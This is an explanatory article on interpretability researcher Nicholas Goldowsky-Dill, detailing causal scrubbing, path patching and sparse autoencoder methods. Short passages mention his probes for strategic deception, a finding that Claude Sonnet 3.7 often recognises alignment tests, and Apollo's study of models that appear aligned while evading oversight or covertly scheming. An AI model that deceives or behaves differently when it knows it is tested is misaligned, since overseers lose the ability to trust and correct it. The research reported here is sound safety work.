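# Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill: testing explanations of neural networks and probing models for deception

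## Goldowsky-Dill's career and the ideas his work builds on

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who also goes by Nix, is an AI safety researcher who works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Most of his papers belong to a branch called mechanistic interpretability, which looks for algorithms that people can follow and that are "faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level workings (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*). Researchers can often come up with a plausible explanation of how a network does something, but it is much harder to show that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the computation that actually produces the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill worked on that problem first at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and then at Apollo Research in London, where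 he also worked on the more practical problem of detecting deception by language models from the values they compute internally.

### From Redwood Research to Apollo Research

The earliest work on his public record is causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of neural networks, which Redwood Research published as four forum posts on 3 December 2022. He is one of eight co-authors of the main post, *Causal Scrubbing*. His name is listed third, but the order is alphabetical, according to a note at the top of the post, so it doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

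His contribution is clearer for path patching, a test of which routes through a network a behaviour depends on. He is first author of *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), an April 2023 paper he wrote with three colleagues at Redwood. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work. The paper credits Wang and colleagues (2022) with introducing the basic technique and presents its own contribution as a generalisation.

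By May 2024 he was at Apollo, and three interpretability papers he co-authored came out that month. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) gives the best record of what he did. It proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations (the values it computes internally while processing an input) as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Goldowsky-Dill is third of four authors. According to the contributions statement, Lee Sharkey had the idea and designed most of the experiments, and Dan Braun led the analysis and the software with significant help from Goldowsky-Dill and Jordan Taylor. Goldowsky-Dill led the analysis of reconstruction errors and of one region in a map of the features at layer 10, and made figures with Braun.

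Lucius Bushnaq led the other two papers that month, which had larger groups of authors. One introduced the Local Interaction Basis, another method for finding features. The dblp bibliography page *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill* lists him third of ten authors on that paper, and his forum profile lists him as one of eleven authors of the post announcing it. The other, related paper was about degeneracy in the loss landscape, and he is fifth of its eight authors. In November 2024 he was eleventh of sixteen authors on a paper about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use.

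In 2025 he was first author of two more works, each with three colleagues from Apollo. The first, posted on 6 February and later published at the machine learning conference ICML, used linear probes to look for strategic deception, which means misleading someone to reach a goal rather than making a factual mistake. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of what the model is doing from a weighted sum of its activations. The second, a forum note of 17 March, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognises when it is in an alignment test. He also co-wrote, with 28 others, a long review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The review includes a warning that it need not reflect any single author's views, so it is a poor guide to his.

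His place within Apollo changed during that year. Apollo Research's recruitment notice *Evals Member Of The Technical Staff*, which had a January 2025 deadline, listed six people on the evaluations team, not including him. It also mentioned a separate interpretability team that sometimes helped with evaluations. The next autumn's notice, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, listed eleven people on the evaluations team, including him, and stated that Apollo was not hiring for interpretability roles.

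In December 2024, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) still described technical work on both evaluations and interpretability. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo announced a shift from evaluating models for scheming to studying whether and how scheming will arise as training scales up, which it calls the science of scheming. Scheming here means the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. Apollo said it was making the change because evaluations of today's models cannot predict how the next generation will behave.

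It is unclear whether Goldowsky-Dill still works at Apollo Research. His forum profile listed him as an interpretability researcher there as late as June 2026, but he was not on Apollo's *Team* page in January 2026 or in the staff list on its *About* page that July. The profile may be out of date, or the staff lists may be incomplete.

### Inside a transformer

Most of these methods apply to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and today's chat models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are fixed after training, but its activations, the values it computes as it processes text, depend on the input. Researchers therefore examine the activations to learn what the model is doing with a particular text.

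Each layer of a transformer computes something from its input and adds the result to that input rather than overwriting it. Each position in the text therefore carries a running total, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. In GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters that appears in much of this work, the running total at each position is a list of 768 numbers.

The consequence is easiest to see in a toy case that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use, a network with only two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$. After the first layer the running total is $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$. The second layer takes that as its input and adds its own output, so the whole network computes

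$$G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ now occurs four times, once for each route it can take to the output. It can skip both layers, pass through $f_0$ alone, pass through $f_1$ alone, or pass through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The last two routes meet inside $f_1$, which receives only their sum, so their effects are hard to tell apart just by looking at the network's values.

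A computational graph is a drawing of the same calculation, with functions as nodes and the values that pass between them as arrows. The arrows run from input to output and never loop back. One network has many such graphs, since a researcher can draw a whole layer as one node or split it into smaller components, down to single neurons. This choice determines which claims the researcher can make, because saying that a component matters only makes sense in a graph where that component has its own node. Claims about routes through the graph can be more specific still, because a component may matter for what it passes to one later component but not for what it passes to any other.

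The most important of these components here are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 1,200. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at that position and at every earlier one. A good match gets a large weight, and researchers say the head "attends" to the matching position. Each position also has a value, which determines what information the head copies from it. The head averages the values according to the weights and, after one more linear step, adds the result to the running total.

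### How a model continues "N" with "athan"

Two attention heads in sequence can continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which neither could do alone. Researchers call this behaviour induction and write the pattern as [A][B]...[A], with [B] as the prediction. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 relies on how often tokens follow one another in general and predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan" because the name has already appeared.

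Elhage and colleagues (2021) proposed a mechanism, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues retell its minimal version. It has two steps:

1. In an early layer, a "previous token head" attends from each token to the one before it. At "athan" it finds "N", and adds to the running total there a vector that amounts to "the token before this one was N".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "N" has a query for "N". The key that matches is the one at "athan", because of the vector from step 1. The head attends to "athan" and copies it forward, which raises the probability of "athan" as the next token.

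The second head has to come after the first, because without the first head's contribution, the key at "athan" would contain no information about the previous token, and the second head would have nothing to match.

The explanation is appealing because it is short and assigns each part a role, but Elhage and colleagues themselves noted that real networks might do something more complicated. That made induction a good test case for measuring how much of a behaviour a simple explanation accounts for, and both the causal scrubbing posts and the path patching paper used it for this purpose.

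### Two kinds of evidence

White-box methods examine a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Most black-box safety testing puts a model in a situation and observes what it does, which can miss deception. In its autumn 2025 recruitment notice, Apollo described its central concern as a model that appears aligned but is misaligned and able to evade oversight. Such a model could give the same answers in a test as a trustworthy one. The outputs that people see may also be incomplete. In a forum comment, Goldowsky-Dill reminded another user that the reasoning shown in a chat interface was a summary and that users could not see the full version.

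White-box access lets researchers read a model's activations or change them.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to find the heads responsible for induction in a small two-layer model. They started as most investigations do, by inspecting the network, in this case its attention patterns. One head in the first layer mostly attended to the previous token, and two in the second layer looked like induction heads. The patterns were good evidence about where those heads get their information, but could not show that the model's predictions depend on that information. A network may compute something that later layers ignore, or that has only a small effect on the output.

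To find that out, a researcher has to replace an activation with a different value, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. The path patching paper gives an example from Vig and colleagues (2020), in which a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she", but switches to "he" when "nurse" is replaced with "man". Vig and colleagues then replaced the activations of individual neurons and attention heads to find which of them carry the effect. If changing a head's activation changes the pronoun, the head has a causal role in the choice of pronoun, at least for sentences like this one.

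Vig and colleagues altered parts that they thought important and looked for a change in behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors instead altered everything that should not matter if a hypothesis is true, and checked that the behaviour stayed the same. This is a more demanding test of an explanation, because a part can have some effect on the output without being the main reason for it. If the behaviour stays the same when everything else has changed, the unaltered parts were enough to produce it on those inputs.

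Linear probes are a way to read a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations contain information that correlates with the label. This doesn't show that the model uses that information, or that the information concerns deception itself rather than something that happened to accompany it in the examples, such as tone. Sharkey and colleagues write in a section heading of their review that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A correlation may be enough for an alarm, provided it still holds in the situations where people rely on the alarm, but it isn't enough to explain why the model behaved as it did.

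Combining the two kinds of evidence helps, though less than one might expect. Goldowsky-Dill discussed an example in a forum comment on inference-time intervention. The technique's inventors trained a probe on every attention head of a language model to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They selected the 48 heads where the probes were most accurate. While the model answered new questions, they shifted those heads' activations towards the "true" side by 15 standard deviations along that direction, and the model gave markedly more answers that were both truthful and informative.

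Goldowsky-Dill worried that readers would conclude the inventors had found the model's concept of truth, though he noted that the inventors had not claimed this. He thought much of the gain came from style, because the altered model seemed humbler, stuck more closely to facts and avoided the traps in this dataset. The push might bring out the persona of a more careful speaker, and prompting the model to do well on the questions would produce the same sort of shift. The experiment proves that changing those 48 heads changes the answers, but on his reading the direction of the push could represent caution as easily as truth.

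## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation by swapping activations

When Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors published causal scrubbing in December 2022, researchers had no standard way to measure how good an explanation of part of a neural network was. Redwood Research described the usual methods as ad hoc and gave two examples. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited the neurons they thought held a fact in GPT-2, and the model then behaved as though the edited version were true. Olsson and colleagues (2022) supported their account of induction heads with six separate lines of evidence. In both cases, readers had to understand the behaviour and the explanation in depth to judge whether the explanation was good. The Redwood team wanted something closer to an automatic software test, which would make larger models easier to study and might let a computer search for the explanations that score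 best.

In causal scrubbing, a researcher simultaneously swaps every detail of the activations that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right, then measures how much of the behaviour remains.

### Turning an explanation into a hypothesis

The researcher first writes the explanation down as a formal hypothesis with three parts:

- $G$, a computational graph of the model.
- $I$, a simpler graph that interprets the model. Its nodes usually compute things a person can name, such as "the string starts with an open bracket".
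- $c$, a map that assigns each node of $I$ to a node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow between two nodes, $G$ must have an arrow between their counterparts.

Any part of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis. The behaviour to explain is an average over a dataset, most often the model's average loss. Loss is a measure of error that is low when the model gives right answers a high probability.

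Researchers may redraw $G$ however they like, as long as it gives the same output on every input. For example, they can split a component's output into a predicted value plus the prediction error. They can then hypothesize that only the predicted value matters, which is much more specific than claiming that the component matters.

In the team's worked example, the model receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, component B does the same for the second, and component D uses both results to compute whether either number is greater than 3. If the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) can be replaced with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. A might also encode the exact number, but nothing later in the model should depend on it. B's activation on (8, 0, 4) is not an equivalent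 replacement, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

### Swapping everything together

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset. Its correct answer is the one that the model's final output has to match.
2. Start at the output node. For each important node that feeds into it, draw a new input on which the matching node of $I$ has the same value as on the reference input.
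3. For all the unimportant nodes that feed into it, draw one input at random and use their activations on that.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each important node, with its newly drawn input as the reference, until every route reaches the model's input.
5. Run the model forward on this patchwork of inputs and record the loss. Average over many reference inputs.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which "either" is true. The algorithm might draw (1, 9, 2) for D, since "either" is also true for that input. To match (1, 9, 2), A needs an input whose first number is 3 or less, perhaps (2, 7, 7), and B needs one whose second number is greater than 3, perhaps (0, 8, 5). D then combines activations from two inputs that have almost nothing in common with (5, 6, 7), and the model never runs on (5, 6, 7) itself. If the hypothesis is right, the final answer should still fit (5, 6, 7). A component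 that is on several routes can need a different input for each, so the algorithm gives every route its own copy of the component.

Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on a randomly drawn input. Researchers often used a simpler replacement, either zero or the component's average activation over the dataset. Redwood Research preferred resampling because the component may never produce those values, and nothing in training determines how the rest of the model responds to them. That response can distort the score. For example, if replacing an irrelevant component's activation with its average happens to raise the model's predictions, removing the component will look harmful on data where the predictions are usually too high and helpful where they are too low.

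Replacing a component's activation with a constant can also hide the component's importance. A model might normally rely on one module but have learned in training to use another whenever the first outputs zero. Setting the first module's output to zero would then barely change performance, so the module would look useless. Swapping in its output from another input would give the model wrong information, and the drop in performance would show that the model relies on the module.

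### Scores on bracket matching

The team reported results as the share of performance that a scrubbed model recovers:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss and $L_0$ is a baseline loss that represents explaining nothing. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't a true fraction, and it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

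One experiment used a three-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It is right on 99.99% of random strings. A person could do the task by reading from right to left and tracking the nesting depth, which must never go below zero and must end at zero. Earlier work at Redwood suggested that the model does something similar, with the job divided between heads. The team tested three claims:

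- **Claim 1:** two heads check that the string starts with an open bracket and has equal numbers of each kind. A third head checks that the depth never goes below zero. Nothing else matters to the verdict.
- **Claim 2:** the two counting heads get their count from a particular head in the first layer, at the position of the first bracket.
- **Claim 3:** the depth-checking head gets a separate result from each position in the string.

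Claim 1 alone recovered 93%. Adding claim 2 gave 88%, adding claim 3 instead gave 84%, and all three together gave 72%. Scores tend to fall as hypotheses become more specific, because more specific hypotheses allow more swaps, and any small inaccuracy can then lower the score. The test of the full hypothesis combines activations from up to 51 different inputs.

These numbers are less impressive than they look. Here, 100% is the model's own loss of 0.0003, and 0% is the loss when the correct labels are shuffled, which is 4.30. The shuffled baseline is very easy to beat because the model is extremely confident, and confident mistakes greatly increase the loss. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of 0.573. On the team's scale that program would score about 87%, well above the full hypothesis,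 whose loss was 1.22.

The team acknowledged the comparison but still thought the result was meaningful, because a scrubbed model keeps the original's overconfidence and would probably beat the constant guess after recalibration. The accuracy results give this view some support, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

The 88% score is weaker support for claim 2 than it appears. When the team fed the counting heads the first-layer head's output on a random string, the score fell only to 84%. Most of the 88% therefore did not depend on where the count came from.

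### Scores on induction

The other experiment, described in the companion post *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested an explanation that many researchers already accepted. The model had only two layers, both attention layers with eight heads each. The team chose passages of web text ending in a token after which induction often helps, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Its loss was 0.160. When they ran the two induction heads on an unrelated passage and everything else on the original passage, the loss rose to 0.213. The experiment's scale sets 0.160 as 100% and 0.213 as 0%, so a score measures how much of the induction heads' contribution survives and can't be compared with a score from the bracket experiment.

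The naive hypothesis, which closely followed the two-step mechanism, was that an induction head's query and value depend only on the token at their own position, and that its key depends only on what the previous token head copied there. Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90%, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries 51%. Together they recovered 35%. Some researchers behind the earlier induction heads paper had guessed roughly this result when the team described the experiment to them, so specialists already suspected that the hypothesis left a lot out.

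The team then revised the explanation to include what it had missed. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way. Accounting for the average effect raised the score to 62%. Assuming that the induction heads match on the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. For example, in a text about the Dursleys, whose name the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", a match on both "D" and "urs" is better evidence for "ley" than a match on "urs" alone.

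Three other first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Running these and the previous token head on the real text, with no swaps, brought the score to 91%. But the hypothesis then included no claim about what those heads do, so the score was less informative than it looks. The team then tested a more definite claim, that the three heads act as if each attended only to the current token, and the score was 86%. This refined explanation is much more accurate than the naive one but much harder to state briefly.

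### How a wrong explanation can pass

A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the dataset, because they permit the same swaps. Features that usually occur together cause a milder version of this problem, as in the bracket experiment. The team's first version of claim 1 said that the two counting heads checked only for equal numbers of open and close brackets, and it scored 88%. Adding the check for an open bracket at the start raised the score to 93%, but no one could have told from the 88% alone that a check was missing. Redwood Research regarded this as a common way for an explanation to be partly correct, and thought its importance depends on how reliable the explanation needs to be.

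A hypothesis can also score well because it omits something. Suppose a model uses a rule of thumb that sometimes fails, and has other components that counteract it. On a dataset where the rule always works, those components only hurt performance. If a hypothesis ignores them, causal scrubbing scrambles their activations, so the rule appears to explain more of the performance than it does, and the researcher never learns that the other components exist.

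To address this problem, the team proposed using an adversary. One side proposes a hypothesis, and the adversary can make it more specific in whatever way most changes the scrubbed model's behaviour. If the original hypothesis left out an important mechanism, the adversary can add it and expose the gap. The team thought this would probably solve the problem. They also thought other methods shared the problem, since any explanation of a network is an argument that a further argument might overturn.

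Outside researchers found another way for false explanations to pass the test. Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, applied it to artificial graphs whose workings they already knew. It confirmed true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was. But some false hypotheses passed because the swaps improved the output on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average loss unchanged. The Redwood team had chosen to compare averages, which allows this cancellation, because matching the model's behaviour input by input would require explaining its random errors too.

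Causal scrubbing also has practical limits. A hypothesis may require a swap with an input that has an exact property no other input in the dataset has. Redwood's example was a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Generating suitable inputs instead of searching for them would avoid this problem. Continuous quantities are harder to handle because two inputs may almost never have exactly the same value. The team experimented with a looser version that gives some swaps a higher probability than others, but had not decided how it should work.

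Causal scrubbing can also require a lot of computation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every route from it to the output. In the worst case, the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation. According to a reply under the post, Redwood knew about this and had tried several times to fix it.

### Was it worth doing?

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the eight authors, expressed doubts about the project in a comment. His biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the project's scores were much lower, and he couldn't tell whether the explanations were good enough to help with alignment or too incomplete to be useful. He suggested using the score to search for explanations but judging them by whether they help with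 a practical task, such as constructing inputs that make the model fail.

In a later review, he said the work mainly contributed negative results about interpretability. He was glad that those results led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He still considered the score the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. He thought few people had adopted it because it is tedious to implement and makes their explanations look bad, and in his opinion those explanations are bad. He also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model.

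Another commenter in the same thread replied that they had used their own version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and that those explanations held up quite well. Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. All these successes involve very small models, which Shlegeris had exempted from his criticism, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. The commenter also conceded that the method's tendency to produce low scores had put people off.

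Another commenter worried that the test is too strict. The bracket scores had a different problem, because 0% was set so low that a weak result looked respectable. Without an agreed baseline, it is hard to judge an explanation by its score, whether high or low. Shlegeris was speaking only for himself, and Goldowsky-Dill continued to work on interpretability at Apollo.

### A close relative: causal abstraction

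Causal abstraction, a similar method that predates causal scrubbing, also pairs a network with a simpler causal model and tests the match by swapping activations. An early version dates from 2020, according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, and Geiger and colleagues set out the method at length in 2025.

Causal scrubbing differs from causal abstraction mainly in that it uses only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged, whereas causal abstraction also uses swaps that should change it. In the example with three numbers, a researcher could run the network on (5, 1, 7), for which "either" is true, and replace A's activation with the one from (2, 0, 4). The simpler model predicts that the answer will change to false, and the researcher checks whether the network's answer does too. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, someone on the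 Redwood side replied that the tests could push the network into states it never normally reaches, so a correct explanation might fail.

Jenner and his co-authors compared causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and a third method, and showed that each accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

### The AlgZoo challenge

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set a stricter standard. ARC looks for formal network explanations that a computer can use even if no person understands them, and Redwood had named that search as a possible use for causal scrubbing. ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters trained on simple tasks, and challenged other researchers to explain them.

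ARC requires an explanation to yield a mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy, which means working it out from the weights instead of running the network on many examples and counting the mistakes. ARC then asks whether the estimate is as precise as one from random testing that uses the same amount of computing. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 in a handful of operations, while random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

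The challenge centred on a network with 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 internal neurons after each, and then picks out the position of the second-largest number, correctly 95.3% of the time. Goldowsky-Dill took up the challenge in a comment and found a pattern in four of the neurons. At each step, a matrix of weights $W_{hh}$ carries the neurons' values $h$ forward from the step before. For neuron $n$ at step $t$, he found that

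$$(W_{hh}h)_{n,t} \approx a_n(\delta)\,M_t + b_n(\delta)\,\max(S_t, 0)$$

where $M_t$ is the largest number so far, $S_t$ is the second-largest, and $\delta$ is how long ago the largest appeared. The coefficients $a_n$ and $b_n$ change with $\delta$ in a regular way. The formula fits the activations with an $R^2$ of 0.992, meaning that it accounts for 99.2% of their variation, though the figure is closer to 95% for some subsets.

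He called this "far from a complete explanation by your standards". He only partly understood how the weights produce the pattern, and he had not looked at large parts of the network. The close fit shows that the formula describes what those four neurons pass on, but estimating the network's accuracy would also require accounting for the other 12 neurons and for how the network turns the outputs of all 16 into an answer.

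## Path patching and learned features: finding which parts of a network matter

In causal scrubbing, a researcher has to state what each important component computes. Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues published four months later, requires the researcher to state only where in the network a behaviour happens, as a set of routes from input to output. The researcher then checks whether those routes are enough to produce the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call this a simpler special case of causal scrubbing. It also takes less computation, because each test combines activations from only two inputs.

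Wang and colleagues used the original version of path patching in 2022 to study how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. It replaced what one attention head passes to the query, key or value of later heads. The 2023 paper extended the method to any set of routes through any computational graph and added a way to score the result.

### Giving each route its own input

In the two-layer toy network, the input can take four routes to the output. Path patching gives each route a separate copy of the input:

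$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The copy $x_3$ goes through both layers, $x_2$ through $f_1$ alone, $x_1$ through $f_0$ alone, and $x_0$ skips both. If all four copies are identical, this is the original network.

Suppose a researcher thinks that both layers matter but that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ produces. Then the only unimportant route is the one through both layers. The researcher takes a reference input $x_r$, whose output the network should still give, and a counterfactual input $x_c$, often another example from the same dataset. The unimportant route gets $x_c$ and the rest get $x_r$:

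$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = f_1\big(x_r + f_0(x_c)\big) + x_r + f_0(x_r)$$

If the hypothesis is right, the output should match the network's output on $x_r$. Replacing $f_0$'s output everywhere would test a different claim, because it would also change what $f_0$ sends directly to the output.

Path patching gives all unimportant routes the same counterfactual input. If three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them, a shared input gives an average the network could really produce, whereas three different inputs would give one it might never produce. Sharing the input also means that two routes that cancel each other out can count as unimportant together, even though changing either one alone would alter the output.

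Real networks almost never pass such a test exactly, so the paper measures how far they miss. Let $\delta$ be some measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect (AUE) of a hypothesis $H$ is the average difference that the swaps make:

$$\text{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]$$

The average total effect (ATE) is the difference when every route gets the counterfactual input:

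$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\right]$$

The proportion explained is then $1 - \text{AUE}/\text{ATE}$. It is 100% if the swaps change nothing, 0% if the hypothesis does only as well as the claim that no route matters, and negative if it does worse.

The paper normally measures the difference on each example before averaging, so a gain on one input can't cancel out a loss on another, as it could in causal scrubbing. The baseline can still make a poor hypothesis look good if the model is very confident, as happened with the bracket classifier. The paper suggests then dividing by the loss of a uniform guess, or of a guess based on how common each answer is.

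### Induction, route by route

Goldowsky-Dill and his co-authors returned to induction in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer. They used 100,000 passages of web text and tried to account for the loss at every token, not just at tokens where induction often helps. On their scale, 0% is the result of swapping everything that passes through the two induction heads. They started with the standard mechanism and added routes where it fell short.

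| Hypothesis | Routes that count as important | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The token itself, directly to the induction heads' queries and values; the previous token head to their keys | 28.2% |
| Positional | Also routes from the relevant token through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Also routes from the last three tokens to the queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Final | Also routes that tell head 1.5 which token it is attending to | 73.5% |

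The positional and long versions make much the same corrections as the causal scrubbing team made earlier. They account for first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and for matches on more than one token.

In a new last step, the researchers looked at the long hypothesis's effect on individual tokens to see where it failed. One article mentioned the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model used induction to predict "Folk". Swapping out the extra routes through head 1.5 (head 5 of layer 1, counting from zero) made the model worse at induction, so it did better on "Jazz" but worse on repeated tokens such as "Newport".

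The researchers proposed that head 1.5 has a second behavior, which they called parroting, in which it predicts that a token will appear again simply because it has already appeared. Its attention patterns supported this, since it repeatedly attended to words such as "Brazil" and "UFC" whatever the context. The long hypothesis left about 24% of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, but about 54% on tokens that repeat an uncommon earlier one. The causal scrubbing study was less likely to detect parroting because it had selected tokens where induction often helps.

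A hypothesis that counts every route as important scores 100% by definition, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The final step is persuasive because it added a small, specific group of routes for a stated reason and raised the score by 18.3 percentage points. Even so, more than a quarter of the effect remained unexplained in a model with only 16 heads.

### Which number, or whether it is a number

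The choice of counterfactual input determines what a patching experiment can find. The paper shows this with prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number from 0 to 100. GPT-2 tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, and round numbers are especially likely. The researchers wanted to know which heads use N to choose the continuation.

They tried two interventions on each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. One, which Meng and colleagues had used, corrupts the head's input with random noise. The other is path patching, with N replaced by a different number. More heads appeared to matter when they used noise, including 5.6 and 6.1.

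| Heads changed | Numerical completions with noise | Numerical completions with another number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Noise can remove both the value of N and the information that N is a number, while replacing N with another number changes only its value. The results therefore fit the researchers' speculation that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that a number comes before the hyphen, though the drops for single heads are only a few percentage points.

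In the row for all heads, the number swap changed the model's predictions more than noise did, with a KL divergence of 3.108 against 2.328, so it was not simply a weaker intervention. (KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are the same.) After the swap, the model still predicted numbers, but different ones.

Someone studying how GPT-2 picks the next number can therefore exclude heads that only detect numbers, but would need a different counterfactual to study how it detects them. The researchers thought path patching kept the activations closer to those the network normally produces. They acknowledged, however, that without a known right answer, nobody can tell which map of the heads describes the mechanism more accurately.

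### Enough is not everything

For the same behaviour, a simple automated search added heads to the hypothesis one by one, starting with those that had the largest individual effect. Two of the 144 heads recovered 72.8%, and eight recovered 98.0%. The high score is not enough to show that these eight heads are nearly the whole mechanism.

Suppose five identical components decide an output by majority vote. Any three always agree and form a majority, so a hypothesis that includes only three has an AUE of zero, even though the other two do the same job. Something similar can happen in a real network when several related rules of thumb feed into a function that levels off, because once most of them agree, the others hardly change the result. A researcher who wanted to remove the behaviour would need to know about all of them.

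The score also applies only to the inputs tested. Routes may cancel on one dataset and not on another, and a sample can miss rare inputs on which the explanation fails badly. The paper tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not show that a low AUE makes an explanation useful for anything else. It suggested monitoring as a use for future work to explore, but reported no experiment on it. If the routes that explained a behaviour in training stop explaining it in deployment, the model may be producing the same output for a different reason.

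### From heads to features

Head 1.5 also illustrates a problem that better scoring can't solve. If one head does two jobs, heads are the wrong units for listing which parts of a network matter. Neurons have the same problem. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes neurons that respond to unrelated concepts as a major obstacle to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers therefore look for features, which they usually define as directions in a network's activation space. At Apollo, Goldowsky-Dill worked on two ways to find them.

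A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $a$ at one point in a model in two steps:

$$\text{Enc}(a) = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \text{SAE}(a) = D^\top \text{Enc}(a) + b_d$$

The encoder gives each feature a strength, and ReLU turns negative strengths into zero. Each row of $D$ is the direction for one feature. For GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues rewrote lists of 768 numbers with a dictionary of 46,080 features. Ordinary training minimises

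$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a - \text{SAE}(a) \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert \text{Enc}(a) \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the error in rebuilding the activations and the second discourages the use of many features at once.

Braun and colleagues objected to the first term. It rewards a feature for capturing variation in the activations, whether or not the rest of the model depends on that variation. They replaced it with a test of the output. They put the autoencoder's version of the activations back into the model, ran the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compared the new predictions $\hat{y}$ with the original ones $y$:

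$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert \text{Enc}(a) \rVert_1$$

This is end-to-end training. Its weakness is that the altered activations might reach the right prediction by a route that the original model doesn't take. The team therefore tried another version, which also penalises differences from the original activations in every later layer. Three autoencoders at layer 6 did similar damage to the model's loss, which is normally 3.139:

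| Training | Features active at once, on average | Features in use across the data | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the number of active features held equal, both new kinds raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary kind did. Using a larger dictionary or twice the data did not noticeably improve the ordinary kind. The new kinds' features were no harder to interpret in an automated test, in which one language model described the features and another used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. The new kinds took 2 to 3.5 times as much computing time to train.

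Plain end-to-end training used the fewest features at once, but it is the least trustworthy account of the model because its activations in later layers were far from the originals, and retraining from a different random start produced quite different features. Training to match the original activations in later layers as well largely fixed both problems.

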